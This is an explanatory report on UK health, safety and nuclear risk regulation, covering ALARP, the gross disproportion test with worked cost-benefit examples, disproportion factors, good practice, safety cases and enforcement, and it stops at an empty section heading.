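Nuclear inspectors use the bands more directly than most of their colleagues. Their assessment principles have long contained two figures for each kind of risk, a Basic Safety Level near the top of the tolerable band and a Basic Safety Objective near the bottom. *The new safety assessment principles*, a note by the consultancy Risktec on a seminar the inspectorate gave in 2007, reports that the upper figure used to be called the Basic Safety *Limit*. It also reports that the inspectors now treated every figure except the legal limits as a target, to be met so far as is reasonably practicable.

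ONR's July 2026 draft of *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* sets the Basic Safety Level for a person's risk of death from radiation accidents at 1 in 10,000 a year, and the lower figure at 1 in 1,000,000. Both apply to anyone, on or off the site. For a worker, the upper figure is ten times stricter than HSE's ceiling, but it excludes the risks from routine radiation doses and from other accidents, such as falls.

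Other figures limit how often accidents of a given size may happen, with size measured by radiation dose in millisieverts (mSv). For scale, the average nuclear worker received between 1 and 5 mSv a year around 1990. The Basic Safety Level is one accident a year at any one facility for accidents that would give somebody outside the site between 0.1 and 1 mSv. This limit becomes ten times stricter with each tenfold increase in dose, down to 1 in 10,000 a year for doses above 1,000 mSv. The lower figure, the Basic Safety Objective, is 100 times stricter at every step.

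A plant that exceeds a Basic Safety Level does not automatically have to close. ONR says the framework has no legal status, and that some older installations may fail to meet it because of their original design or deterioration. Even at the top of the triangle, an operator may continue, but only if it can show that no reasonably practicable measure would reduce the risk in the short term. Inspectors should also look for a plan to reduce the risk as quickly as is reasonably practicable. Otherwise they should consider shutting the plant or restricting what it does.

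ONR also allows periods of heightened risk, for instance when an operator has to break into an old waste container to empty it. The operator can't justify the extra risk only by its short duration or by averaging it over a longer period, and inspectors should be wary if the deadline keeps moving.

At the lower end, companies came to use the Objectives as design targets. EDF Energy's *Review of PSA results*, part of the safety report for the UK EPR reactor, compares the reactor's calculated risks with the Objectives. It cites HSE guidance that meeting them can be important in arguing that a new reactor's risks are ALARP. ONR (2026) now wants to replace "numerical targets" with "risk indicators", and the Objectives with Regulatory Focus Levels. Inspectors should stop asking for improvements once a credible estimate of the risk falls below these levels, but ONR insists that companies should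 not treat them as targets. According to ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles for future UK nuclear* (2026), the consultation on these changes closed on 18 September, and the final version should appear in December.

### Objections to the numbers

The evidence behind the limits is old. HSE based the workers' ceiling on the dangerous trades of the 1980s, and the road comparison for the public was already out of date by 2001, when the risk had fallen to 1 in 16,800. HSE did not lower the ceiling to match. It argues that the ceiling is a backstop for the hardest cases, and that the duty to do whatever is reasonably practicable pushes everyone else well below it. This fairly describes most industries, so tightening the ceiling might cause them little difficulty. Even a limit of 1 in 5,000 would be more than twice the average risk in farming. A tighter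 limit would be harder to meet in small, dangerous occupations such as diving, whose risks don't show up in industry averages.

Regulations set legal limits on radiation doses, but the limits on the risk of death are HSE policy, and nobody voted on them. A group of HSE officials and seven outside advisers prepared the nuclear document. The advisers included the head of the national radiation protection body, an Oxford psychologist and the chairman of a gas company. Nobody in the group was there to represent people who live near a plant. HSE could cite the consultation and the Hinkley Point inquiry in its defence, and it left Parliament and the public to weigh nuclear power's benefits against its risks. Critics could object during the consultation, but when Barnes asked for a stricter general limit, HSE made the decision itself.

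The most awkward problem is the quality of the risk estimates. For the public, the tolerable band runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000,000, a factor of 100. In 1988 HSE calculated the chance of an uncontrolled release from a reactor at about 1 in a million a year, then allowed for human error and other factors it could not quantify, and concluded that the true figure lay between that and 1 in 100,000. A tenfold error would move a risk halfway across the band on the logarithmic scale HSE uses. HSE says many of its comparison figures also have large margins of error. Some are too high because engineers build in caution, and others are too low because they ignore injuries and delayed deaths.

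HSE's rule of choosing cautious numbers makes analysts less likely to miss a danger, but it can also put a safe plant above the limit. The limits come from records of real accidents, so ONR wants inspectors to compare them with realistic, best-estimate figures. Those figures can still leave out dangers that nobody thought of.

HSE's main answer is to rely less on the estimate. It expects companies to follow good practice whatever the calculated risk. If the likelihood of an event is very uncertain, its procedure is to assume the event will happen and focus on the consequences. If those are uncertain too, the analyst deliberately assigns plausible ones. This leaves no probability to compare with 1 in 10,000.

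HSE has also set limits that are not expressed as a probability of death. In 2001 it had maximum exposure limits for airborne substances with serious effects and no identifiable safe level. It set each limit at the level that was reasonably practicable in the kind of work where exposure was hardest to control. HSE placed these limits at the top of the tolerable band, with any exposure above them counted as intolerable. Below them, employers still had to reduce exposure as far as was reasonably practicable. HSE noted that these limits did not correspond to its numerical limits on risk.

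## How large must a cost be before it is grossly disproportionate?

Most British workplaces are already far below the ceiling, so what the law demands of them depends on when they can stop spending. Where established good practice doesn't settle the matter, inspectors and companies can turn Asquith's test of gross disproportion into a formula. A company may refuse a measure only if

C > DF × B

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*, a guide for inspectors, gives the same rule as a ratio. A cost is grossly disproportionate if C/B is greater than DF, where C is the net cost of the measure to the company, B is the money value of the harm the measure would prevent, and DF is the disproportion factor. With a factor of 1, this would be an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, and a company could refuse any measure that cost more than its benefit.

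If the harm consists only of deaths, then

B = F × N × VPF × T

F is the reduction in the accident's yearly frequency, N is the number of deaths avoided per accident, VPF is the value of preventing a fatality, and T is the number of years the plant will go on running. Because F is a reduction, a valve that halves the chance of an explosion has half the calculated benefit of one that eliminates it. For measures that save lives in an accident without making it less frequent, such as a stronger control room, the analyst multiplies the unchanged frequency by the number of deaths the measure would avoid.

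The VPF is the sum the UK government uses in its appraisals for one statistical death avoided, not the price of a particular person's life. Suppose 100,000 people each face a 1 in 100,000 chance of being killed by a hazard, and each would pay £20 to remove it. Together they would pay £2 million to prevent, on average, one death. The official value also includes lost output and medical costs.

HSE's checklist still gives the 2003 value of preventing a fatality (VPF), which was £1,336,800, or twice that for a death from cancer. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers the Control of Major Accident Hazards regulations for sites that hold large quantities of dangerous chemicals, put it at about £1.65 million in 2008. The examples below use £2 million because it is easy to multiply. That is about a fifth more than the 2008 figure, but prices have risen by far more than a fifth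 since then, so it is on the low side for 2026. Benefits are proportional to the VPF, so using £2.5 million would raise each of them by a quarter.

### One plant, worked through

Suppose an explosion at a chemical plant would kill 20 people. Analysts estimate its frequency at 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for another 25 years. A measure that eliminated this risk would prevent an average of 0.0002 deaths a year, worth £400, or 0.005 deaths over 25 years, worth £10,000. With a disproportion factor of 10, the company can refuse the measure only if it costs more than £100,000.

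The benefit is only £10,000, even though 20 lives are at stake, because the explosion has a 1 in 4,000 chance of happening during the life of the plant.

In the checklist, HSE works through almost the same case with the 2003 values, and also counts the people who would survive with injuries:

| Harm | People | Value each | Value over 25 years at 10⁻⁵ a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 20 | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
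| Permanently incapacitating injury | 40 | £207,200 | £2,072 |
| Serious injury | 100 | £20,500 | £512 |
| Slight injury | 200 | £300 | £15 |
| Total | | | £9,283 |

HSE multiplies the total by 10 and concludes that it might be reasonably practicable to spend up to about £93,000. The injuries add 39 per cent to the value of the deaths. If the injury values had risen at the same rate as the VPF, including the injuries would raise the limit in the £2 million version from £100,000 to about £139,000.

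HSE calls this a method for "coarse screening", and it leaves out several benefits that the same checklist allows, such as avoiding ill health, environmental damage, emergency services work, evacuation and decontamination. UKOPA, the pipeline companies' association, pointed out that the example has no clean-up costs, even though earlier HSE guidance for chemical sites had told companies to include them. It asked HSE to be more specific about the benefits it expected to see.

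### What counts as a cost

A company can count the cost of installing, running and maintaining the measure, and of training people to use it. It can't count costs that fall on anyone else, or the cost of an expensive version when a basic one would do the job.

The company must also subtract any gains from the cost. If a new control system costs £150,000 but saves £60,000 in maintenance, its net cost is £90,000. That is below the £100,000 limit, so the company has to install it.

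Whether an avoided loss reduces C or increases B can change the result considerably. Suppose the explosion would also destroy equipment worth £50 million. At a frequency of 10⁻⁵ over 25 years, avoiding that loss is worth £12,500. In the checklist, HSE generally treats avoided damage as a saving, so the company subtracts £12,500 from the cost. In the COMAH guidance, however, HSE suggested that the benefits might include the avoided loss of asset value. The £12,500 would then be multiplied by 10 and raise the limit by £125,000, more than the 20 deaths contribute. The checklist makes one exception, for plant that serves a safety purpose, such as treating hazardous waste. HSE says companies might need to count the cost of restoring such plant as a benefit, and concedes that this can create a bias in favour of safety.

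HSE does not require companies to consider the damage a disaster would do to their reputation, share price or market share, though it notes that these often strongly influence decisions to invest in safer technology. UKOPA likewise said that loss of business and reputation can be the dominant factor in a company's own analysis. A company that includes these losses will often find that a safety measure is worth its cost even without a disproportion factor.

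Shutting a plant down to fit a safety measure can cost more than the measure itself. A company can count lost production during the work, and any permanent slowdown of the plant, as part of the cost. But if lost production is its main reason for refusing the measure, the company should show that the cost would still be grossly disproportionate if the work were done during planned maintenance.

HSE distinguishes lost production from deferred production. If an oil platform stops for ten days, the oil stays in the ground and the company can sell it later. The company can therefore count only the "interest" on the delayed income, plus its operating costs during the work and any extra operating costs at the end of the field's life. At a rate of 3.5 per cent, delaying £10 million of income by a year loses the company about £340,000. If the company can recover the oil only at the end of the field's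 life, 20 years later, it loses about £5 million, or half the value of the income.

A company's ability to pay doesn't count, and neither does the financial viability of the project. HSE says that it must give all companies "a level playing field". Otherwise the neighbours of a struggling firm would be entitled to less protection than the neighbours of a rich one, and the struggling firm could undercut its competitors because it was excused from safety measures it couldn't afford. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* has the same rule for nuclear sites. The rule also means that rich companies don't have to spend more than others on the same risk.

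### Discounting

Costs and benefits arise in different years, so analysts convert them to present values, counting a pound next year as slightly less than a pound today. The Treasury's discount rate is 3.5 per cent a year, but HSE uses an effective rate of 1.5 per cent for health and safety benefits. The rate is lower because people value safety more as they become richer. The VPF therefore rises each year at the same rate as national income per head, which HSE took to grow by about 2 per cent, and this offsets part of the discounting.

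Discounting can change the answer in either direction. At 1.5 per cent, the benefit of eliminating the explosion falls from £10,000 to about £8,300, so the limit at a factor of 10 falls from £100,000 to about £83,000. The company can then refuse a measure that costs £90,000 on the first day, which was compulsory before discounting. A measure that costs nothing to install and £4,200 a year to run has an undiscounted cost of £105,000 over 25 years, so the company could refuse it. At 3.5 per cent, that cost falls to about £69,000 and the measure becomes compulsory.

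HSE is mainly concerned about the second case. A company that refuses a measure with large future costs must show that discounting would not have changed the outcome. HSE also advises caution when a company uses a period longer than 50 years to argue against a measure.

### Where the factors come from

The usual figures come from the Sizewell B inquiry. HSE says its submission proposed a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public. HSE dates the submission to 1987, but the hearings ended in 1985, so the date must be wrong or refer to the publication of the inquiry's report. HSE doesn't explain in that account why it chose these numbers. Its nuclear inspectors started from them, and its inspectors of other hazardous installations used similar rules of thumb.

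HSE later tried to connect the factor to the tolerability bands in its COMAH guidance. It assumed that the factor would rise with the risk and be at least 1 throughout the tolerable band, because anything lower would be a bias against safety. In the intolerable region the factor is in effect infinite, because the company must act almost regardless of cost. In the broadly acceptable region it is zero for a company that already follows good practice, although the company should still consider obvious and cheap measures. HSE reported that somebody had suggested 10 as the upper value, and admitted that the way the factor changes with risk was "still unclear".

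HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, a note for inspectors of hazardous installations, has slightly different figures. HSE has marked both documents as withdrawn.

| HSE source | Situation | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Sizewell B submission | Workers | Up to 3 |
| Sizewell B submission | Public, low risk | 2 |
| Sizewell B submission | Public, high risk | 10 |
| Checklist | Explosion killing 20 | More than 10 "unlikely" |
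| COMAH guidance (withdrawn) | Tolerable band | At least 1, with 10 suggested as the upper value |
| HID's approach (withdrawn) | Close to broadly acceptable | At least 1, possibly at least 2 |
| HID's approach (withdrawn) | At the ceiling | At least 10 |

At the ceiling, one document gave 10 as the maximum factor and the other gave it as the minimum. In slides from a pipeline operators' meeting, UKOPA (2006), the factor is "rarely" above about 30.

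Even if everyone agreed on the factors for the highest and lowest risks, they could still disagree about the factors in between. Suppose the factor is 2 for a member of the public whose risk is 1 in a million a year and 10 for one whose risk is 1 in 10,000. Someone facing 1 in 100,000 is halfway between them on the logarithmic scale that HSE uses for its diagrams, which gives a factor of 6. But if the factor rises linearly with the risk itself, it is less than 3. For the chemical plant, the limit would be £60,000 with the first factor and about £27,000 with the second. HSE advises looking at the factors used for similar hazards or in the same industry, and arguing the case from there. The COMAH guidance also allowed inspectors to raise the factor if there were hospitals, or many children or elderly people, nearby, since these people are harder to evacuate and may be more easily hurt.

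### Why the scale is tilted

HSE describes the factor as a bias on the side of safety, and gives uncertainty as one reason for it. Estimates of rare accidents are imprecise, and underestimating the risk leads to deaths. HSE argues that a factor that rises with the risk partly compensates for this, because there are more unexpected deaths when the risk is high.

HSE also accounts for uncertainty elsewhere, which weakens this argument. It expects companies to use cautious estimates and to test how far the result depends on them. In the checklist, HSE warns that some inputs could be wrong by a factor of 3 or more. Unless the company has already used the extreme value, a cost that exceeds the limit by less than that factor is not "a compelling indication" that the measure is unreasonable. In the chemical plant example, a company using middling estimates might therefore be able to refuse the measure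 with confidence only if it cost about £300,000, rather than £100,000. Some of this caution surely counts the same uncertainty twice.

Fairness is a better reason for the factor. In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a pound saved by a plant's owner cancels out a pound's worth of danger to a neighbour, even though they are different people. With the factor, the owner can leave the danger in place only if removing it would cost several times what the neighbour's added safety is worth. The VPF is also an average for small risks. Someone who already faces a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying each year would probably pay more than the average to remove part of it, which is a reason for the factor to rise near the ceiling.

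The burden of proof supports the same conclusion. The company knows what its equipment costs and how its plant works, and it gains from overestimating the cost and underestimating the danger. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* describes the process as adopting measures unless the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate, rather than balancing costs and benefits. The company therefore has to justify leaving a measure out, as it would in court.

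### The economists' objection

Spending £100,000 to avoid 0.005 deaths costs £20 million per death avoided. If a road scheme or a hospital can save a life for £2 million, the same £100,000 would save ten times as many people there. Applying a factor of 10 therefore appears to sacrifice several people in one place to protect one in another.

In *The economic impact of ONR safety regulation*, Radov, Spackman and Koenig (2016), economists whom ONR commissioned to study its own effects, argue that safety spending has the best economic effect when the last pound spent buys a pound's worth of benefit, broadly defined. They say that "disproportionate" spending by definition goes beyond this point. In their view, no other public service would consider a factor of 2 good practice for well-understood and extremely low risks, especially when the money could save lives elsewhere. The UK government's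 *Managing risks to the public appraisal guidance* similarly favours consistent values across departments, which would increase spending on some risks and reduce it on others.

A common reply is that the money would not otherwise go to hospitals, which is right about any single decision by a private firm. If the law let a chemical company skip a £100,000 valve, the company would keep the £100,000. Customers and shareholders eventually bear the cost of such valves, though, and could have spent the money on their own safety. At old nuclear sites, the taxpayer pays for the clean-up, so a pound spent on removing a tiny radiation risk does compete with the health service.

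Another reply is that B leaves out some effects. A major nuclear accident could change a country's energy policy and destroy public trust in the regulator, and B includes neither. Radov and colleagues agree that regulators should allow for such effects. They also find it reasonable to demand more as a risk approaches the ceiling, rather than have a sudden cut-off there. But they think a multiplier to cover all the unvalued effects looks arbitrary, and would rather have inspectors judge those effects openly in each case. This concedes a good deal, because if B included everything that matters, a factor of 1 might require nearly as much spending on safety as HSE's factors do now.

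Andrew Evans, a transport safety expert whom Radov and colleagues quote, argues that the factor is out of date. The widow in *Edwards* received £984, or about £27,000 at 2009 prices, while the VPF in 2009 was £1.59 million, about 60 times as much. He suggests that judges in 1949 needed "gross" disproportion because they had only these low compensation payments to compare costs with, and that the modern VPF already corrects for this. His inference about the judges is a guess. Asquith did not mention a sum for the miner's life, and Radov and colleagues accept that nobody knows what value he had in mind, if any. Compensation to a widow also measures something different from what people would pay to avoid a death.

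Evans's argument alone isn't enough to reject HSE's factors, because they date from the 1980s, when analysts already had a VPF. But Radov and colleagues add that the VPF has risen a great deal in real terms since the 1970s. HSE does not seem to have lowered the factors to compensate, so the duty has become stricter without anyone deciding that it should.

It is less clear how much money is at stake, because few people do the calculation. Radov and colleagues found an explicit factor in only one case in their interviews, a factor of 10 for a large hazard. Nuclear inspectors mostly compared plants with good practice and left the company to raise the subject of cost, and few seemed to know about ONR's scale of 2 to 10. Radov and colleagues worried more about the effect of the wording. Inspectors who believe the law requires disproportionate spending may demand it without calculating anything,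 and a company has to feel very strongly before it will complain. Yet the researchers also expected that a test of "proportionate" spending would usually lead to very similar outcomes. That is hard to reconcile with the view that the present wording causes serious waste, and they had almost no cost data that could settle the question.

They also said that, as far as they knew, no other country copies the UK's gross disproportion test. They overlooked Australia, but they gave a telling example from Europe. A group of European nuclear regulators led by ONR first proposed the phrase "grossly disproportionate" for a common approach to reactor safety, then settled for "disproportionate" in its 2017 draft because it was unclear how the British term could fit into some countries' laws.

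### The J-value

The engineer Philip Thomas and colleagues developed a rival method, the J-value, in the 2000s. It measures the benefit of a precaution as extra life expectancy instead of deaths avoided. The analyst uses income per head, remaining life expectancy and an estimate of how people trade income against longer life to calculate the most it is worth paying for a given gain. J is the actual cost divided by this maximum. A precaution with a J below 1 is worth buying, and one with a J of 10 costs ten times as much as its benefit justifies.

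The two methods disagree most about radiation. If value is proportional to years of life lost, a death from radiation-induced cancer counts for a little under half as much as a fatal accident, because it takes about 15 years of life instead of 35. In HSE's checklist it counts for twice as much as a fatal accident. Supporters of the J-value see the doubling as an arbitrary allowance for dread, while others would say that people do fear cancer more and that a regulator should respect this. The J-value also gives less weight to protecting old people, who have fewer years to gain, and it needs its own disputable assumptions about how income and long life combine to make people well off. An analyst using it still has to estimate how often the accident will happen.

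### When the frequency is wrong

B is proportional to F, so any error in the frequency passes straight through to the answer. The same plant looks like this at four different frequencies:

| Frequency per year | Chance over 25 years | Benefit of eliminating the explosion | Limit at a factor of 2 | Limit at a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 40,000 | £1,000 | £2,000 | £10,000 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 4,000 | £10,000 | £20,000 | £100,000 |
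| 10⁻⁴ | 1 in 400 | £100,000 | £200,000 | £1 million |
| 10⁻³ | 1 in 40 | £1 million | £2 million | £10 million |

The disproportion factors under debate range from 2 to 10, a fivefold difference, but errors in the estimated frequency of an accident can be larger. In its note on hazardous installations, HSE said that estimates of frequency may be out by "an order of magnitude or more". Analysts often get a frequency by multiplying other estimates together, so two such errors can easily combine. Suppose a pump fails about once in 100 years and the emergency shutdown misses 1 failure in 1,000, giving an explosion frequency of 10⁻⁵ per year. If both estimates are ten times too low, the true frequency is 10⁻³ per year, and the company should be prepared to spend £10 million rather than £100,000.

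Accident records don't help much. If 100 such plants all ran for 25 years and the frequency really were 10⁻⁵, there would be a 98 per cent chance that none of them exploded. If it were ten times higher, the chance would still be 78 per cent, so a clean record would be only weak evidence for the lower frequency. The difficulty is much worse for a kind of catastrophe with no record at all, such as one caused by AI.

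In its short guide to ALARP, HSE calls it "obviously proportionate" to spend £1 million to prevent an explosion capable of killing 150 people, but it doesn't state how likely the explosion is. If the chance were 10⁻⁵ a year, preventing those deaths over 25 years would be worth £75,000, and even a disproportion factor of 10 would raise the limit only to £750,000. Counting injuries could bring the limit to about £1 million, but the spending would still not be obviously proportionate. HSE's judgement may well be right, but the reader has to assume that the explosion is more likely than 10⁻⁵ a year, or feel that 150 deaths at once are worse than this calculation allows.

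HSE does not rely on cost-benefit analysis when the inputs are this poor. Where there is good reason to think that serious harm might occur, and the evidence is too uncertain for the analysis to rule a measure out with confidence, its inspectors were to apply the precautionary principle. Companies should then adopt measures that look reasonable on their face, even if the accident is a remote possibility. The analysis is therefore left to decide cases where cost and benefit are far apart. HSE's other example is spending £1 million to prevent five workers from bruising their knees. At its 2003 value of £300 for a slight injury, the cost is more than 600 times the benefit, and no plausible error in the estimated frequency of injury would change the result.

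## What must a company show, and when is good practice enough?

Most ALARP decisions involve no calculation. HSE says it probably makes most of its judgements by comparing what a company does with relevant good practice, meaning the standards for controlling a hazard that HSE recognises as satisfying the law when properly applied. A workshop owner who wonders whether a saw needs a guard looks up the guidance on saws. She doesn't have to estimate the risk or weigh the cost, because the people who agreed the guidance have already done so for workshops like hers.

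HSE treats good practice as a minimum, however low the estimated risk. The owner can't leave the guard off even if she calculates that the risk is tiny or runs the saw for only ten minutes a week. HSE gives a similar example in R2P2, where the guard is required however short the period of use. She may choose a different method if she can satisfy HSE that it controls the risk at least as well. UKOPA (2025) similarly tells pipeline operators that a cost-benefit analysis can't be the only argument for a decision and can't undermine existing standards.

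### Who decides what counts

An Approved Code of Practice is the strongest kind of good practice. According to HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003), a company that follows such a code has done enough to comply with the law on the matters the code covers. If prosecutors prove that a company did not follow the relevant part, the court will find the company at fault unless it shows that it complied with the law in some other way. In 1996 the Health and Safety Commission limited the use of these codes, partly by requiring clear evidence of a significant or widespread problem.

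HSE's own guidance also counts as good practice. HSE may recognise documents from other government departments, standards bodies, trade federations, professional institutions and sports governing bodies. HSE can also recognise an unwritten practice if it is well defined and established in an industry.

HSE says it settles these questions by consensus, after discussion with employers, trade unions, suppliers and others. Sometimes accidents start the process. After several fatal tower crane accidents, HSE ran experiments on mechanical failures and worked with the industry on a revised British Standard for using the cranes safely. In other cases a trade body writes the text. The UK Lubricants Association worked with a panel of its own and HSE's experts to produce a guide to metalworking fluids, which can harm the lungs and skin.

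Companies therefore help to write the standards by which inspectors judge them. HSE has some protection against a standard that suits only the industry. Before recognising one, it checks that the people who wrote it considered the risks, costs and technical options, and that they preferred removing a hazard or controlling it at source to relying on procedures and protective equipment. It also warns inspectors that a practice can be universal in an industry without being good practice. A high standard doesn't become compulsory just because a few ambitious companies have adopted it. But HSE makes these judgements itself, so the protection depends on how well it knows the industry.

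Good practice also goes out of date. In 2018 the International Agency for Research on Cancer published new evidence that fumes from welding low-carbon steel, not only stainless steel, can cause cancer. HSE issued a safety alert, changed its guidance and sent inspectors to check. A standard can also become too low when better equipment appears or existing equipment becomes cheaper. In *Baker*, the knitting employers could rely on the 1972 noise code for most of the years in dispute, but employers cannot assume that a code will protect them indefinitely.

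When a standard rises, new plants have to meet it. The owner of an old plant must compare it with the new standard and make any reasonably practicable upgrades, which may not fully meet the standard. Fitting a safety system into a working plant usually costs more than designing it in, may endanger the people who install it, and protects people for fewer years. Two similar plants can therefore both comply with the law even though one is more dangerous.

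### When the standards run out

Good practice is sometimes not enough. HSE's design guidance, *Policy and guidance on reducing risks as low as reasonably practicable*, says a complex plant needs a separate assessment as a whole, because connecting pumps and valves that each meet their own standard can create risks that none of the standards covers. Most guidance for onshore industries also does not deal adequately with danger to the public.

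A new technology may have no good practice to follow. HSE would then see whether it could borrow or adapt standards from a comparable activity. For genetically modified micro-organisms, the law requires laboratories to apply the general principles of good microbiological practice and to keep up as the science changes. Once a company has gone as far as existing practice allows, it has to ask what else it could do and compare each further measure with the risk. HSE calls this deciding on "first principles". It says common sense and professional judgement are often enough, but a new technology with potentially serious consequences may need a more detailed comparison.

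In a recent example from HSE, an operator used a converted gas platform to inject carbon dioxide into an empty gas field under the North Sea, the first such test in Great Britain. HSE staff explained what they expected, left the operator to find its own solutions, and inspected the work onshore and offshore during the test.

### A chemical site, step by step

Operators of the sites that hold the largest quantities of dangerous chemicals must show in a written safety report that they have taken all the measures necessary to prevent major accidents. HSE does not prescribe a method, but its withdrawn COMAH guidance describes a sequence of steps some operators had used. Suppose the site stores chlorine in a large tank near a housing estate.

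The operator first lists its dangerous substances, how much of each it holds and where. It describes who lives and works nearby, and any neighbouring plant that could cause an accident on the site or be affected by one. It also shows that its precautions at least match current good practice. Next, it identifies the possible major accidents, such as a ruptured tank or a tanker driving off with the hose still attached. There are usually too many to study each one closely, so it picks a representative set.

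For each accident in the set, the operator estimates how likely it is, how far the gas would spread and how many people it would kill or injure. It plots the results on a chart divided into the three tolerability bands. The operator must act immediately on anything intolerable. For accidents in the broadly acceptable band, a comparison with the relevant standards should be enough. In the tolerable band, the operator groups accidents by severity and works through each group, starting with the most frequent, asking two questions about each accident.

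The first question is "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" The answer is a list of measures, with no numbers. HSE thinks an operator will rarely run out of options short of closing the plant, and it gave its inspectors a database of possible measures to check the list against. For the chlorine tank, the list might include keeping less chlorine, fitting a valve that closes remotely and installing gas detectors. *Guidance on Risk Related Decision Making* (2014), from the offshore industry's trade body, Oil & Gas UK, ranks such measures, with removing or shrinking the hazard first and evacuation and rescue last.

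The operator must also answer the question "Why have I not done it?" If a measure looks reasonable to an engineer, the operator has to adopt it or show that the cost is grossly disproportionate. The operator can also point to new dangers that the measure would create. HSE gives the example of replacing a bulk store with drums, which would protect the neighbours but endanger the workers who change the drums. The operator can't answer that the risk is already below the upper limit, because that is true of everything in the tolerable band.

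The questions resemble the method that the Australian critics of ALARP recommend, which starts with a list of every possible precaution. But by the time the questions apply, the operator has already sorted the accidents into bands, so it may never list the precautions for an accident that it wrongly places in the bottom band.

The order in which an operator considers its options can also change which ones the law requires. Suppose it must spend up to £100,000 to remove a risk completely, and proportionately less to remove part of it. A £10,000 alarm would remove 70 per cent of the risk, and an £80,000 valve would remove 90 per cent. If the operator starts from the present situation, it must fit the valve, because the limit for it is £90,000. But if it fits the alarm first, the valve removes only another 20 per cent of the original risk, so the limit falls to £20,000 and the operator can refuse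 the valve.

Oil & Gas UK acknowledges this problem and suggests considering how certain each measure is to work and where it ranks. HSE's rule is stricter because inspectors should compare every option with the same starting point and expect the one that leaves the least risk. This works if the operator presents both options together, but it is less clear what an inspector could do if the operator fitted the alarm years ago and "the present situation" now includes it.

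### How much analysis is enough

HSE expects more analysis as the risk increases:

| Where the risk falls | What the operator has to show | Kind of risk assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Broadly acceptable | That it follows up-to-date standards that fit the operation | Mostly descriptive |
| Lower part of the tolerable band | Which further measures it considered, and why it left any out | Descriptive, with some rough numbers |
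| Near the ceiling | The same after a more thorough search, possibly with a formal cost-benefit analysis | Fully quantified |
| Intolerable | No argument is enough; it must reduce the risk almost regardless of cost | |

A descriptive assessment can still be useful. In 1993 HSE studied the annual street fair at Pinner in north-west London, which attracted about 50,000 people. Its staff watched workers set up, run and dismantle the rides. They ranked the dangers on a five-point scale from "very low" to "very high", and nobody estimated a visitor's chance of being crushed. The organisers then made changes, and HSE found significant improvements the following year.

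Matching the analysis to the risk is somewhat circular, because the operator has to know the risk before it can tell how much analysis it needs. HSE dealt with this by giving its inspectors quick methods for estimating the scale of the worst accident, which helped them judge whether the operator's report went deep enough. Full quantified assessment took time and skill, and operators had been reluctant to pay for it.

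In HSE's approach, the risks are ALARP when neither the inspectors nor the operator can identify a further measure that looks reasonable. This is a sensible place to stop, but its reliability depends heavily on how well they know the plant.

### Permission in advance

Most employers don't have to show HSE anything until an inspector visits. For a few activities that could cause a disaster, the company must make its argument beforehand, usually in a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. AI researchers have since borrowed the term.

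The offshore oil industry came under this system after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in July 1988. Lord Cullen's inquiry made 106 recommendations in November 1990, and the government immediately accepted them all, according to Barrell (1992). One of the main recommendations was to make a single division of HSE responsible for offshore safety and nothing else. HSE must now accept an operator's safety case before the operator can run an installation.

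In nuclear power, a company needs a site licence from ONR, whose inspectors assess its safety cases. ONR publishes principles to guide these assessments, but says the principles are not sufficient on their own as design standards. For chemical sites, HSE or ONR assesses the safety report jointly with the environmental regulators.

For chemical sites, HSE told its inspectors to decide as a team whether the operator had made its case, with managers settling disagreements. The team was to meet the operator in person whenever an accident could kill many people. If a proposed design doesn't reduce the risk to as low as reasonably practicable, HSE can reject the safety case, ask for a different option or stop further work.

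If a business could not achieve its essential purpose without a particular design, HSE says it could not stop the business from going ahead by rejecting that design. It could only ask how to reduce the design's risks. HSE expects such cases to be rare, since most businesses have several ways of achieving their purpose. This argument does not exempt a company from the ceiling.

### What inspectors can do

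HSE most often enforces the law by giving advice and writing to the company requiring it to act. An inspector can also serve an improvement notice, which requires the company to put something right by a deadline, or a prohibition notice, which requires it to stop a dangerous activity. Ignoring either notice is a crime. Where an activity needs permission, HSE can change or withdraw that permission. In England and Wales it can prosecute, and in Scotland it recommends prosecution to the procurator fiscal, the local public prosecutor.

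A company that has broken the law also pays for the time inspectors spend helping it put things right. It has a right to appeal, and HSE must tell it how.

Outside the permission regimes, HSE has to find the problems itself. It receives over 40,000 reports of health and safety concerns a year from workers, the public and others, and about half of its inspections are part of campaigns against particular dangers. Where a company must submit a safety case, HSE can refuse permission before the company exposes anyone to the danger. But accepting a safety case does not prove that an installation is safe, and some safety cases have been badly wrong.

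### Taking safeguards away

Companies sometimes use the cost test to justify giving up a precaution they already have, which engineers call "reverse ALARP". Oil & Gas UK describes a typical case, in which a safety device breaks on an installation that will close soon. The company argues that repairing the device would cost far more than the few remaining years of protection are worth.

The calculation often comes out in the company's favour. Take the chemical plant from the earlier examples, where an explosion would kill 20 people and has a chance of 1 in 100,000 a year. Suppose a device that prevents the explosion would cost £50,000 to repair, and the disproportion factor is 10. If the plant will run for another 25 years, the limit is £100,000 and the company has to repair the device. If the plant will close in two years, the benefit is £800 and the limit is £8,000, well below the cost of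 the repair.

Oil & Gas UK rules the argument out. It reasons that since the company fitted the device, fitting it must be good practice, and good practice is compulsory. The company can do without the device only if the original reason for it has gone, for instance because the hazard no longer exists.

HSE reaches nearly the same result by a different route. It does not normally accept less protection than current good practice would provide, and says it will relax a precaution only in exceptional cases. It would consider doing so if, for example, new evidence showed that a substance was far less toxic than people had thought, or if far fewer people were now at risk. There is also a practical reason for this, since if a short remaining life excused a company from repairs, owners could save money by letting their safety equipment decay towards the end, when the rest of the plant is also wearing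 out.

Oil & Gas UK's reasoning goes too far, since companies sometimes install more than good practice requires. HSE allows a company to drop a standard it set for itself and return to one that HSE accepts as ALARP. So an inspector has to find out whether the device was ever part of good practice, which the company's decision to buy it doesn't show.

### Hazards nobody can quantify

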